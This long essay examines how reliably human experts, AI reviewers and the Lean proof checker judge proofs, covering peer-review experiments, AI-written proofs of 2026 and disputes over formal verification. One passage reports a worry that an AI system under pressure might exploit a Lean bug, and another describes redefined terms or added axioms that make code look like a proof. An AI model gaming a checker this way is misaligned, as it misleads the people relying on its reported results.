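The medical journal *BMJ* tested its reviewers by sending them papers with deliberate mistakes. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), the 607 reviewers missed most of the major errors on average.

The trial in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) tested whether training helps reviewers. One group attended a workshop, another worked through a self-teaching package on what editors want, and a third received no training. According to a summary by ASAPbio, a group that promotes openness in scientific publishing, both trained groups then found significantly more major errors than the untrained one. Six months later the advantage had gone. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer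 training, including some on grant applications, and concluded that training may slightly improve people's ability to detect errors.

Training also made the *BMJ* reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. They may have become better at spotting errors, or just more severe. The trial can't show which, because every test paper contained serious errors and a reviewer who rejected everything would have done well. To measure false rejection as well as false acceptance, the experimenters would have had to include some sound papers.

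### Disagreement over a short proof

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether a few lines of undergraduate calculus were a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and respondents who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

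When Inglis and colleagues showed the mathematicians who had accepted the proof an objection that others had raised, most of them kept their verdict. They knew about the doubtful step and thought the proof was acceptable despite it, so the disagreement was not mainly due to carelessness. Critics and later defenders of Heegner's paper similarly disagreed over how much an author may leave to the reader.

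People may be more confident when rejecting a proof than when accepting one because they can usually point to a step they think is wrong, while someone who accepts a proof can only report having found nothing seriously wrong. But those who reject a proof confidently can still be mistaken, as Heegner's critics were.

The experiment used only one argument, so it can't show how often mathematicians disagree in general. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found much more agreement. Nearly all the disagreement was about two arguments, one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer. The mathematicians regarded both as unusual and knew that colleagues might judge them differently. There was a strong consensus that the proofs using standard methods were valid.

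This is some of the best evidence that mathematicians seldom reject a correct proof when it is short and conventional. It is weaker evidence about how they judge proofs like Apéry's or Mochizuki's, which were neither short nor conventional. The split over the computer-assisted argument also resembles the trouble that Hales's referees had with his proof of the Kepler conjecture, though that proof was much longer.

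### How mathematicians check a proof

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of mathematicians and beginning students as they judged whether short arguments were valid. Students in earlier studies had often done no better than chance at this task. In this experiment, the students spent a larger share of their time looking at formulas than the mathematicians did. The mathematicians looked back and forth between neighboring lines more, apparently to work out the unstated reason why one line follows from the last. Even so, the mathematicians sometimes disagreed with each other about whether an argument was valid.

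Weber (2008) observed mathematicians checking proofs and then interviewed them. Sometimes they checked a step by trying it on an example rather than deducing it, much as Apéry's audience tested his formula on a calculator. An example can quickly show that a step is false, but a step that holds in several examples may still be false.

Mathematicians also rely on each other to check proofs. In *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed mathematicians about how they read proofs and identified three strategies: going through the proof line by line, breaking it into larger parts and asking how they fit together, and trusting that other competent people have checked it. Trust saves a lot of work, and most of mathematics would be unusable without it. But it also means that when ten mathematicians agree about a proof, they may all be relying on one person's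 judgment.

These studies are small, and people who know they are being watched may read more carefully than usual. So the studies are better evidence about how people check work than about how often they make mistakes.

### When two committees judge the same papers

Experimenters can also study reviewers without knowing which papers are correct, by having two groups judge the same papers. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS did this in 2014 and 2021 by sending a sample of its submissions to two separate committees. In both years the committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but each rejected many of the papers the other accepted.

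Agreement of this kind is easy to overrate. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers by drawing lots, they would both accept 1/16 of the papers and both reject 9/16, so they would agree on 62.5% of them. A more informative measure is the share of one committee's accepted papers that the other also accepted, which would be a quarter if they drew lots.

The NeurIPS results are strong evidence that luck affects which papers a selective conference accepts. But reviewers also consider whether a paper is interesting and how it compares with others competing for limited places, so two committees can agree that a paper is correct and still disagree about whether to accept it. Even when two committees agree about a paper, both can be wrong about it.

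Boudreau and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested for a bias that reviewers might share. They randomly assigned medical researchers to evaluate grant proposals, so evaluators' choice of what to read could not explain differences in scores. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals that combined topics in ways rarely seen in earlier research and to proposals close to their own specialty.

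Novelty therefore counted against a proposal, as in other studies of funding, whereas Teplitskiy and colleagues found that it helped papers at journals. The experiment can't show whether the evaluators were too wary of novelty. That would require funding a random selection of the proposals, whatever their scores, and seeing how they turned out.

### Researchers' taste and the TASTE benchmark

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied whether AI models could predict which proposals experienced researchers would prefer in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems. They first had to find out whether the researchers agreed with each other.

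A Claude model wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four scorers, who first worked alone, then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences between proposals on the same question with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Someone choosing at random would agree about half the time.

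| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed barely more often than chance, and discussing the proposals with one colleague did not bring them closer to the other pair overall. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for people who were strongly confident after the discussion, who accounted for 65 of the 353 comparisons. An editor who collects several opinions might therefore learn more by asking how sure each reviewer is, at least after the reviewers have heard an opposing view.

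Recordings of the conversations help explain the disagreements. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can correct such mistakes. More careful reading would not have settled the 23% of disagreements that came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, or the 21% that came from different views of how much importance, novelty and practicality should count.

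For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77% of the time. For this estimate, they drew each proposal's score at random from those given by the other pair of researchers, because often neither of them had scored both proposals. In the 50 cases where at least one of them had, agreement was 83%.

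Neither figure means that researchers are right roughly four times in five, because the benchmark contains the clearest cases and defines the correct answer as whichever project one confident person preferred. Nobody carried out the proposed research to see which project was worth more.

The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, made the same choice as the researchers 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tries out of 20, so this result is only narrowly better than guessing. The other models all scored within that range, and some of them changed their estimates considerably when Baig and colleagues reversed the order of the two proposals. Models also tended to favor whichever proposal answered the research question more directly, although they, like the researchers, had been instructed not to focus on that. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered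 different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers more often, 69% of the time.

Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance on this test. With so few pairs, though, it is hard to rank the models.

It is less clear that the models have poor judgment. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Before the discussion, the researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each.

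A model that disagreed with the experts because its judgment was better than theirs would also get a low score on TASTE, since a benchmark built from experts' opinions cannot detect when the experts are mistaken. Baig and colleagues mention other studies that score research taste by how experiments turn out, which avoids this problem.

### Strict and lenient judges

A small change in instructions can turn one kind of error into the other. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether AI models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. For some of the proposals, experts gave their own verdicts, and these serve as the standard. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, judged them once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to be much more critical:

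| Instructions | Unsound proposals it rejected | Sound proposals it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.5% | 91.9% |
| Critical | 92.1% | 30.2% |

With the critical instructions, the model rejected nearly all the bad proposals but also about 70% of the good ones. It was hardly better at telling them apart: if half the proposals were sound, its overall accuracy would be 64% with the ordinary instructions and 61% with the critical ones. The better choice depends on the share of proposals that are sound and on how harmful each kind of error is. Critical instructions suit a pile of claimed proofs that are almost all wrong, provided that someone rechecks the rejects.

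The *BMJ* reviewers who recommended rejection more often after training may have shifted in the same direction as Qwen, but finding out would require a test that includes good papers. An editor who asks referees to be "rigorous" should expect them to catch more errors but also to reject more good papers.

Experts now grade AI-written proofs too, but this grading has not yet shown how often they reject correct ones. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model in one test got "six or seven" of ten research problems right. Such grades measure the model by assuming the graders are correct. To measure the graders, someone would have to secretly include proofs that a computer had already verified, rewritten in ordinary mathematical prose, and count how many the experts marked wrong.

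### From an experiment to a famous claim

Participants in these experiments usually spend minutes or hours on something that matters little to them. A mathematician who takes a claimed proof of a famous conjecture seriously may spend months on it, write to the author and consult colleagues. That should remove many hasty errors, such as misreadings. A reviewer's chance of missing a planted mistake in one sitting is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that a whole field will miss it after a year.

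Adding more experts does not always help. Suppose nine people judge a claim independently and the majority decides. If each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, because the claim contradicts something they all learned, the majority is right about 27% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them. Most people who heard the Monty Hall problem were probably in this second situation. We can't determine from an experiment's average error rate which situation applies to a particular claim.

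Experts' judgments are also rarely independent outside experiments. Experimenters can keep reviewers apart, but number theorists in the 1950s heard that Heegner was wrong before they read his paper, and some may never have read it. Their agreement therefore added almost no evidence beyond the opinion of the few who had looked at it.

However, one reader who works through a proof and can explain the difficult step may persuade everyone else, as Birch and a few others did for Heegner. If 20 people each have an independent 10% chance of managing this, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. A field can therefore be reliable even if individual readers often fail, as long as enough capable people try. None of these experiments measures how many would try, because the experimenters decide who reads what.

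## AI proofs written for human readers

Mathematicians who write a difficult proof usually have to wait until someone capable decides to read it. In 2026, AI companies instead recruited readers for their most important proofs. This gave mathematicians a lot of practice judging AI-written proofs, but the companies often chose both the proofs and the judges.

### Ten problems with unpublished answers

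On February 5, 2026, eleven mathematicians posed ten questions from their own research. Most were lemmas, small results needed to prove a larger theorem. The mathematicians had solved all ten but had not published the answers, so no AI system could find them online. They kept the answers encrypted at first (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*) and released them about a week later.

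The organizers had already tried the questions on public models, including GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. According to The Sociable, the models confidently produced proofs for all ten, but experts found only two correct. A mathematician who received such a proof that month and knew nothing else about it would have been right to expect a mistake.

The organizers did not grade the answers others sent in (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026), so the companies had to find their own judges. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and at first thought six of its proofs were likely correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), posted six days after the proofs, cut this to five (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10). OpenAI had wrongly accepted the proof for problem 2 and changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other people's analysis. Its staff had also helped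 the model by suggesting that it retry promising strategies, asking it to expand steps that experts found unclear, and sometimes picking the best of several attempts.

Google DeepMind ran two versions of its mathematics agent, Aletheia, without any such help. Neither returned an answer to problems 1, 3, 4 or 6. Feng, Jung and colleagues report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026) that at least two academic mathematicians, some partly affiliated with Google, judged the answers to each of the other problems.

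| Problem | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, by five votes to two |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |

The experts accepted nine of these 12 proofs, but an AI reviewer had approved all 12. Feng and colleagues had instructed a Google model to check each answer as a referee for a top journal would. It rejected one answer to problem 3 as wrong, revised version A's answers to problems 5 and 7, and rated the other ten flawless.

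One of the revised proofs, Version A's for problem 7, still contained a basic error. For a polyhedron, the Euler characteristic is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces, which for a cube is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. If a symmetry swaps the points of a finite shape in pairs, leaving none fixed, the shape's Euler characteristic must be even. The proof applied this rule to spaces that might not be finite in the sense the rule requires. The organizers had warned about this mistake in their comments on the problem.

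The AI reviewer's false rejections are harder to count. Feng and colleagues give no expert verdict on the answer the reviewer rejected, and Aletheia also discards its own attempts when they fail its checks. The team designed it this way because they think many researchers would prefer fewer, more trustworthy proofs. This saves readers time, but any correct proof Aletheia discards never reaches a person who might recognize it.

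### A proof that divided the experts

The experts disagreed only about Version B's answer to problem 8. Three outside specialists in symplectic geometry, the problem's field, had judged it correct before the deadline. A mathematician at Google then expressed reservations, so Feng and colleagues collected more opinions. In the end, three specialists and two mathematicians from neighboring fields accepted the proof, while one from each group called it incomplete.

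The proof takes a surface made of flat pieces and smooths it near each corner. It must then extend the smoothing along the edges that join the corners. The two dissenters wanted more detail about this second step. None of the seven experts named an error. Most, including some who voted for the proof, found parts of it sketchy and thought it needed revision before publication. Feng and colleagues had defined "correct" as publishable after minor revisions, and concluded that the experts agreed about the mathematics and differed only on how much revision counts as minor.

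Inglis and his colleagues had found much the same split over a few lines of calculus. The two dissenters were asking Aletheia to fill a gap. A list that recorded only "correct" or "incorrect" would have made their votes look like false rejections.

For a second batch of problems in June, the organizers took over the grading and tested four systems themselves. Harvard FAS reports that 30 mathematicians, whose names the organizers kept secret, spent two days refereeing the answers. The AI systems' proofs also lacked citations. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Nature that this was "egregious", particularly on a problem that several models had solved by adapting an earlier human proof. A referee who doesn't know the earlier work has to check the borrowed steps from the beginning or track down their source, much as Birch had to work through Weber's book to follow Heegner.

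### The unit distance disproof

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. On a large grid of points with whole-number coordinates, a point away from the edge has 12 others at a distance of 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns that distance into 1. Larger grids allow distances that occur more often, but the number of neighbors at such a distance from each point grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*, even *n*^0.01. Erdős conjectured that the same is true of every arrangement.

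In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. The model produced the original proof in one attempt, and people at OpenAI then used the company's Codex tool to improve the writing. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a shorter version of the proof by nine outside mathematicians, with comments from each of them.

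The proof starts with a regular grid in a space with many dimensions. Each grid point has *f* coordinates, and each coordinate is a point in the plane. *U* is the set of steps between grid points that have length exactly 1 in every coordinate. Keeping only the first coordinate of each grid point maps the whole grid into the plane, and any two points that differ by a step in *U* land one unit apart.

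A suitable piece of the grid has at most *A*ᶠ points and at least ½*B*ᶠ unit distances, where *A* and *B* do not depend on *f*. If *B* is larger than *A*, the conjecture is false. For example, if *A* = 10 and *B* = 11, the number of unit distances would grow at least as fast as *n*^1.04.

*U* needs very many members to make *B* large enough. The proof takes its grids from the whole numbers of larger and larger number fields, using a known construction that stops the grids from thinning out. In a suitable field, a prime such as 101 splits into *f* pairs of factors. There are *k* + 1 ways to choose *k* factors from each pair, with repetition allowed, so there are (*k* + 1)ᶠ combinations in all. Factorization is not unique in these fields, so some combinations don't correspond to a number, but the class number limits how many. The combinations that do correspond to numbers provide the members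 of *U*.

OpenAI's model set *k* to 1 and used many different primes. Each extra prime puts another condition on the fields, and with too many conditions no fields are left, so the proof had to balance the number of primes against the number of available fields. Will Sawin, one of the nine, saw after reading the proof that a single prime is enough, because *k* can be as large as one likes without changing the fields. Alon and colleagues call the original argument "unnecessarily subtle". They also replaced its fields with a family that is slightly easier to describe.

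Their version gives an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but that is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture. Sawin later raised it to 1.014114, according to *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026).

The paper has nine authors, but they did not all check the proof independently. Two OpenAI researchers asked Daniel Litt to check it because he knew the relevant number theory. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, calls the model's original proof completely valid. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, writes that he doesn't have the background to assess it in detail, but that he would still have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation. This shows how much he trusted the colleagues who did assess it.

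Computer checks have since made the result less dependent on that trust. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a formal proof in 14,831 lines of Lean and a separate one of about 33,000 lines. Both proofs assume the same two older theorems.

Experts accepted the disproof quickly even though most of them had believed the conjecture. Gowers had thought about the problem a little, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. He misheard the news and spent an evening believing that the model had proved the conjecture. Bloom suggests that people missed the construction because finding it required doubting Erdős, expecting more exotic number fields to be useful, and knowing the right theory. Readers of the model's proof needed only the theory, and OpenAI showed the proof to people who knew it, which nobody did for Heegner's proof in the 1950s.

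### A flawed proof worth repairing

Oxford mathematician Marc Lackenby recognized a good idea in a proof that an AI reviewer had criticized. He had given Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a team of AI agents, an open question from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running collection of group theory problems.

The question, number 21.10, is whether every finite group has a *just finite* description. A description is a list of generators and rules that defines the group, and it is just finite if dropping any one rule makes the group infinite. One generator *a* with the single rule *a*⁵ = 1 gives a group of five elements, and without the rule the group is infinite, so this description qualifies. The rules *a*⁶ = 1 and *a*⁹ = 1 together give a group of three elements. Dropping either rule gives a larger but still finite group, so this description does not qualify.

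The system set some agents to prove the statement and others to disprove it. *AI co-mathematician* (2026), DeepMind's account, says the resulting proof had a gap, which an AI reviewer criticized. Lackenby saw a "really, really clever proof strategy" in the proof, and when he read the criticism he realized he knew how to fill the gap. In *Every finite group admits a just finite presentation* (2026), he explains that the system could not proceed in one case of the argument. He found a fix by analyzing the case carefully, and the system confirmed the fix and wrote it up. A referee later suggested a way to extend the theorem.

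The proof was incomplete, as the AI reviewer found, but an expert could complete it without a new strategy, so discarding it would have been a mistake. Lackenby saw this because the system showed him both the failed proof and the criticism. If it had returned only proofs that passed review, as Aletheia does, he might have received nothing.

### Masullo's draft and its AI-assisted readers

On November 20, 2026, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Masullo wrote the draft without AI, and people used AI models to look for errors in it that month.

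In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) says that the number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading the draft closely for months and that it was "so far looking good". Masullo was supposed to spend a year at Stanford polishing it. But Levent Alpöge had just announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, and Vakil decided to release the draft at once.

According to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models. IANS (2026) reports that Vakil said Masullo would have to resolve the problems before mathematicians could accept the proof.

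A Chinese news report, 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026), says that Masullo and Conrad already knew of scattered gaps, so the case does not clearly show that AI found in hours what an expert had missed for months. Conrad had also not finished his assessment. A blog post, Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes him as saying that the manuscript was still "undergoing major revision". He had given an encouraging progress report rather than a verdict, so he did not wrongly accept the proof.

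The AI-assisted reports don't settle the question either, because a model told to find flaws will often fault sound work too, as in the SoundnessBench test. They are still useful for deciding where an expert should look. Conrad or Masullo can check one suspicious step far faster than anyone can read 940 pages, and reject the complaint if the step is fine.

Alpöge's result covers part of what Masullo set out to prove, and computers have checked it. It leaves Masullo's argument unchecked but removes one reason for doubting it, the possibility that the Riemann hypothesis is false. Stark's paper similarly left Heegner's argument unchecked but removed one reason for doubting it.

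### The October manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers, too many for each to receive the attention that nine mathematicians gave to the unit distance disproof. Its model had tackled about 4,000 problems, and the papers covered 372 of them. By OpenAI's count, the model had fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

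OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day of releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By October 10, 14 other papers had needed repairs. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) consider this normal for research at this level.

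Those 17 papers are 2.4% of the total, but that is not an error rate, because there seems to be no public count of how many papers specialists have read. If they had read all 722 by then, the collection would be very reliable, but if they had read only 50, about a third of the papers they read would be faulty.

Leech and colleagues put the share of papers with complete Lean proofs at 42%, close to the 45% that Xena gave a month later. At the time of their count, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Torres notes that many of the results had still not undergone the recommended tests in mid-November. The roughly 400 papers without complete Lean proofs depend on human readers or on AI reviewers like those Google used. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without formal proofs may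 contain errors.

The June grading of First Proof gives a rough idea of the work involved. Thirty mathematicians spent two days on at most 40 answers, or at least 1.5 person-days per answer. At that rate, 400 papers would take 600 person-days, or about a month for the same 30 people. The real task is harder, because the First Proof problems had human solutions of no more than eight pages, and many of the October papers need one of the few specialists in their subject. But the total is small for a profession with many thousands of members, so the main difficulty is getting each paper to someone qualified to read it.

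Most AI proofs do not get expert readers quickly. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) notes that human experts had unpacked that proof, unlike other recent ones. People who assess AI proofs sometimes rely on AI themselves. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), which draws on reviews of earlier OpenAI proofs, discloses that AI helped with the checking and that its authors are not independent of the project they assess.

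### Rejected or unread

No specialist named in the accounts of First Proof, the unit distance disproof or Lackenby's theorem called a correct AI proof wrong. The two experts who doubted the answer to problem 8 came closest, and they only asked for more detail. This is weak evidence that false rejections are rare, because most of these readers had agreed to read the proofs, often at the request of people who believed the proofs. An editor or busy colleague who receives an unsolicited AI proof has less reason to be patient.

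People outside the profession have dismissed at least one correct proof. In *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, Singal (2026) writes about a woman who said she had debunked Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the many people who spread her claim. People can spread such a claim without reading the proof, so its popularity is little evidence of how experts judge AI-written mathematics.

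A correct October paper without Lean code could be lost through neglect, as Royen's proof nearly was, or because someone wrongly rejects it and nobody checks the rejection. OpenAI's list of withdrawals and repairs would not include either case.

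## AI proofs checked by machine: Connes, Navier-Stokes and Riemann

A computer can check an AI-written proof that no specialist wants to read, provided that the proof comes with Lean code. But "the proof is checked in Lean" can mean several things. In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, listed four questions to ask about such a claim on the blog Xena:

1. Does the formal statement say what the mathematicians meant?
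2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the checker?

Only the first question needs a person's judgment. Computers can answer the other three once someone sets up the tests.

### Whether the statement is the right one

Buzzard's example of a bad statement is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the formal statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement and would only reject an attempt to prove it.

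A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. The code can also be about something else. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw the paper listed with Lean code could easily assume it did.

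Some statements take a long time to read. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Stating what is on the list takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But the proof would not expose a definition that accidentally covered too many groups, because the theorem would still be true, only weaker than it should be.

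AI systems can help with the reading. Lean Pool, an archive of formal proofs maintained by AI agents, has used AI reviewers to check whether formal statements match the results they are supposed to express. The reviewers found some mismatches, but according to Ilin's *Lean Pool* (2026), nobody has independently measured how accurate the reviews are.

### Compiling the code and comparing the theorem

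Compiling is simple in principle but can require a very powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He declined to make any claim about the code until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code compiled on that machine.

Lean code that compiles may not prove what it seems to. It could redefine a familiar term, so that the final theorem looks right but means something else. It could also assume what it was supposed to prove by adding an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof.

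A program called Comparator catches both tricks. Someone writes a short "challenge" file that states the theorem using only trusted definitions and leaves the proof blank. Comparator then checks that the submitted code proves exactly the same theorem. The example in Lean's instructions allows only three axioms, all standard in ordinary mathematics.

### False proofs that Lean accepted

A relatively small program called the *kernel* performs Lean's final check of a proof. In July 2026 it accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

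Ramana Kumar had produced the disproof with AI help. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition. The disproof also passed nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language. Nanoda did check that part, but the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug. Three days after Kumar published the code, another user reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later.

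Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers are worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) writes that he knows of no case where one caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura, who created Lean, replies that the Collatz proof depended on a different bug in each of two programs. Very few false proofs had passed Lean's kernel, so the other checkers had had few chances to catch one, which weakens Paulson's evidence. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would presumably have caught the Collatz proof.

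Since October, Lean has come with a proof checker called con-leche. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude wrote con-leche and proved that it can never accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, supervised the work closely. The proof is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked it. But a false theorem would now have to get past several programs that are unlikely to share the same flaw.

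Some mathematicians worry that an AI system under pressure to deliver a proof might look for a bug in Lean instead. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try this without being asked.

### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, and published 37,000 lines of Lean code. A paper calling the disproof invalid appeared the next day.

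The conjecture concerns how much you can learn about a group from its *von Neumann algebra*, a larger structure built from the group. Different groups can have the same algebra. Take the four two-digit binary numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11. If you add them digit by digit without carrying, every number added to itself gives 00. If you carry and drop any third digit, 01 + 01 = 10. The two kinds of addition give different groups, but both have the same algebra because the algebra of small groups like these depends only on the number of elements.

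Around 1980 Alain Connes conjectured that this cannot happen to a group that meets two conditions. The first is that every element *x*, except the one that does nothing, has infinitely many *conjugates*, which are the elements *gxg*⁻¹ for each *g* in the group. The second, *property (T)*, applies whenever the group acts by rotations and reflections on a space, which may have infinitely many dimensions. If the group moves some vectors arbitrarily little relative to their length, it must leave some nonzero vector fixed.

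OpenAI's construction also relies on the difference between adding with and without carrying. *ICC Property (T) Groups without W\*-Superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) describes how it works. The model combined one group *H* with each of two commutative groups. In the first commutative group, adding any element to itself gives zero. The second has elements that give zero only when four copies are added together. *H* has no elements of this kind, so the two combined groups are different. Their algebras are still the same, because the algebra depends on how *H* moves the points of a space associated with the commutative group, but not on how those points add up.

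The critic was J. L. Nielsen, from a center for topological physics at the University of Kansas. 梦晨's *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关”* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that he traced the definitions through the code and concluded that one of the groups meets neither condition. He suggested three ways in which Lean could have accepted the proof anyway:

- The code might define property (T) incorrectly.
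- The code might prove something about part of the group and credit it to the whole.
- The group in the code might not be the one that OpenAI describes.

Only the first would save the conjecture. Lean rejects a proof that goes from a part to the whole without justification. If the code used a different group from the one OpenAI described, that group would still be a counterexample as long as it met both conditions.

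Nielsen's most specific objection was that the code's lemmas about conjugates deal with a transformed version of the group, and so do not directly cover its central elements, which commute with every element. A group with any central element other than the identity fails the first condition, because a central element's only conjugate is itself. But Nielsen conceded that whether the lemmas cover every element depends on how two parts of the code fit together. If the final theorem states the condition correctly, Lean has already checked that those parts fit.

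He also wrote his objections in Lean. According to his abstract, quoted on social media by theHigherGeometer (2026), they compile with no errors or missing proofs. Unless the checker has a bug, Lean cannot accept both a proof that a group meets a condition and a proof that it does not. Nielsen's code and OpenAI's must therefore be about different groups or use different definitions. Buzzard's first question applies to refutations too, and Nielsen's code can compile without refuting OpenAI's theorem.

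Shuoxing Zhou had meanwhile found another counterexample with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a preliminary manuscript by July 27, before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou's two groups use the same *H* and the same commutative group, and differ only in how *H* acts on it. Zhou wrote a proof for human readers and used Lean to check selected parts. Zhou's paper also describes OpenAI's groups as meeting both of Connes's conditions. Weisstein's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, an entry in the online mathematics reference MathWorld, lists the conjecture as disproved by OpenAI.

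Nielsen was therefore wrong that the conjecture "remains open", and his paper wrongly rejects OpenAI's counterexample. But this is a poor example of experts failing to recognize a correct result, because neither 梦晨's article nor theHigherGeometer's post names a specialist in von Neumann algebras who agreed with him, and Zhou, who does work on them, accepted OpenAI's result. People outside the field had more trouble. 梦晨's article repeated Nielsen's conclusion as fact, while admitting that ordinary readers could not follow the proof.

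His general warning about formal statements was still sound. According to 梦晨, an audit of five widely used collections of Lean problems produced 4,833 findings, including false statements and theorems that were true only because they had no content. All of them had passed the machine's checks.

### Two different proofs of one Navier-Stokes result

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that they can "blow up", meaning that a fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point, which cannot happen in nature. The proof allows an outside force to act on the fluid. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean proof, and Scientific American reported that the Lean certification "all but guarantees its correctness".

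Machine checking guarantees less about the written proof. According to Torres's summary, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, an October paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. When an AI system translates a written argument into Lean, it can prove the same theorem in a different way. The checker then accepts the result even though no one has tested the original argument.

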